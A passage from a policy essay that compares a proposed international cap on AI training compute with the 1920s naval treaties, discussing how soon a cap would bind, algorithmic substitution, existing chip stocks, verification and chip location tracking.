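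The losses also grow much faster than in the naval case. Suppose a country starts with 100 units of capacity under a cap of 110 and would otherwise multiply its capacity by 2.5 each year. It gives up 140 units after one year and 515 after two. In the earlier example, country A gave up about 24 units after ten years. The comparison exaggerates somewhat, because the model values every extra unit equally and the hundredth chip in a cluster may well matter less than the first. Even so, the loss would begin almost immediately.

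For a single training run, even the one-month figure is too high. A company that trains a model for 100 days could reach a cap set 10 percent above that run's compute by training for ten more days. It could also move chips from serving customers to training. Neither step requires new chips, so a cap just above the largest run so far would constrain companies from the start.

Governments could instead let the cap rise more slowly than capacity. A cap that started at 110 and rose by 50% a year would begin to limit the country after about two months, and after three years it would be about a quarter of the capacity the country could otherwise reach. Governments would need a reason other than the chip shortage to accept a limit that tight.

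### Better algorithms and heavier use

After 1922 the navies put their effort into cruisers, whose numbers the Washington treaty did not limit. AI companies under a cap on training compute could likewise put their effort into better algorithms, which achieve more with each operation, or into using more computing power after training, for example by letting a model work longer on each problem.

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, gives estimates that algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The range is wide, but even the lower figure would quickly weaken the cap that Scher and colleagues propose. Developers training within their limit of 10^24 FLOP could match DeepSeek-R1 after about 15 months at the slow rate and about four months at the fast one. Better algorithms can produce the same abilities that the cap was supposed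 to prevent, whereas cruisers were only a partial substitute for battleships.

One response is to lower the threshold as algorithms improve. Scholefield and colleagues review one proposal for governments to meet at least once a year to revise it, and another, from two other researchers, for revisions every couple of months. The naval powers took eight years to add cruisers to their limits, and one conference failed during that time. Revising a threshold every few months would require far better relations than the naval powers had, or an agency with the power to set the threshold itself.

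Scher and colleagues would also restrict research that brings superintelligence closer, and would check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers. These restrictions would go well beyond the naval treaties, which let designers study any ship, and the ABM Treaty, which allowed research on new defences but banned tests. Barnett thinks the small number of leading researchers would make secret programmes easier to notice, but that this advantage would disappear if AI systems could do the research. Heavier use of AI systems after training may also need monitoring, although very heavy use would probably require the same large data centres as training.

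### Chips already in place

When New START expired, stored warheads gave the United States and Russia a way to expand their deployed arsenals before their factories could produce more. Installed AI chips would similarly let a country leaving a compute cap expand its training before it could get new chips. Epoch AI finds that much of the world's AI compute is used outside the leading AI laboratories. Cloud companies and others own that compute and use it for many purposes, and a government or a determined company could redirect some of it to training.

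Switching chips to a large training run would take some work because the chips must exchange data quickly, so a thousand small clusters are less useful than one big one. Barnett warns that methods for training a model across several sites are improving, which would make scattered chips more useful and small unmonitored clusters a greater concern. Countries that expect a ban might also stockpile chips before it takes effect, much as Japan hurried to finish the battleship Mutsu before the 1921 conference.

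The comparison with warheads partly fails because a government can keep a warhead sealed for years at little cost and without losing income, while an AI chip in a data centre is useful every day. Nobody would agree to lock most of their chips away, so inspectors would have to check what the chips were doing, which is much harder than counting them.

### Builders with customers

In 1921 private firms built many of the warships, but governments were the only buyers, so a legislature could stop the race by refusing to fund it. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the AI compute it tracked at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. They can buy more without a vote in Congress. An American government that signed a cap would have to forbid its own companies to do something they want to do and can pay for, and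 it could expect them to lobby hard against the cap.

Some AI company leaders might welcome a limit that applied to everyone. Finke notes that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind said at the 2026 World Economic Forum that they favoured a slower pace, though they doubted that an international agreement was feasible. Each company fears falling behind if it slows down alone, as Britain feared after the First World War. This fear is a better argument for a cap than scarcity, because it would still apply after the shortage ended.

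The greatest difference between AI and warships is that AI earns money in civilian life. A government that cancelled a battleship saved money and lost only military strength. A country that accepted a compute cap would give up future products, and perhaps faster economic growth, as well as any military advantage. The proposals by Scher and colleagues and by Barnett would reduce this loss by letting people keep using existing models. That would protect current income but not the expected profits from better models, which are why investors are funding much of the construction.

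### Telling a forbidden run from a permitted one

Civilian uses also make a cap harder to check. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) studied 24 technologies that states have used as weapons, asking how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses and how widely the armed forces and the economy use each technology. A treaty needs close inspection when the two uses look alike, but close inspection of a widely used technology also reveals secrets about many other activities.

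Battleships were easy to recognise because merchant ships lacked their heavy guns and armour, so the treaties of 1922 and 1930 could work without inspectors. Nuclear plants are hard to tell from bomb programmes, but they are few and separate from the rest of the economy, so most governments have accepted inspections of them. Vaynman and Volpe use the term "dead zone" for technologies that are widespread and whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, including drones, cyber weapons and, since about 1970, satellites. The only agreement they found in this zone was the Biological Weapons Convention, which had serious verification problems. They expect AI to fall into the zone too, and suggest that governments limit the use of such technologies instead of their possession.

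Their study, however, covers AI systems and their source code, and leaves out components such as microprocessors. Large collections of AI chips are more visible. The chips are expensive and specialised, and Barnett notes that most of them, measured by computing power, are in relatively few large data centres. Those sites show up in satellite images and permits. Governments could therefore probably count chips well enough for a cap on the total, as the navies counted ships.

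A cap on training runs would be harder to verify, because the same chips can train a forbidden model one month and answer customers' questions the next. An inspector would need to know what the machines are computing. Companies would worry about trade secrets, and armed forces would resist letting a rival into military data centres, as Britain resisted inspections in 1932 because its stocks were so low. Chips that report their own use might reduce the problem, but Barnett says that the methods for this have to advance beyond prototypes and withstand attacks by states. The difficulty of verification is evidence against an early treaty, though engineers could reduce it in a way that they could not for drones.

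### Buying time, and learning to count

Supporters can reply that a cap may be worth signing even if it does not last. It might delay the most dangerous systems for a year or two, and the inspections and contacts it created could outlast it. Finke points to the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which set no binding limits on emissions but committed its members to research the problem. Two years later, the Montreal Protocol limited ozone-depleting chemicals.

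There is little reason to think that a cap the parties could easily accept would gain much time. By the model's figures, a limit 10 percent above what they could reach would constrain no one for about a month, and a limit far above that would delay nobody. A binding cap could gain time, but the parties would have to give something up from the start. It would also need to include any country that could catch up. Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, and that a pause by both countries without wider enforcement would last perhaps a couple of years.

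The case for monitoring is stronger, because it costs little now and would be useful under almost any later agreement. Barnett recommends that governments find out where existing chips are, require new ones to report their location, and encourage small users to rent computing power instead of buying chips. He also wants to keep chip production concentrated in a few places. All of this becomes harder as chips spread through ordinary sales or smuggling, so there is reason to start now even if no government wants a cap today.

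The shortage may help more with location tracking than with the cap itself. While customers are queuing for chips, the few companies that make them can probably require tracking without losing many sales. Once chips are plentiful, buyers could switch to a supplier that does not require it. American rules could impose tracking on Nvidia and Broadcom fairly quickly, but not on Huawei, which makes its own AI chips in China. Beijing would therefore have to agree to equivalent tracking before either country could rely on the count.
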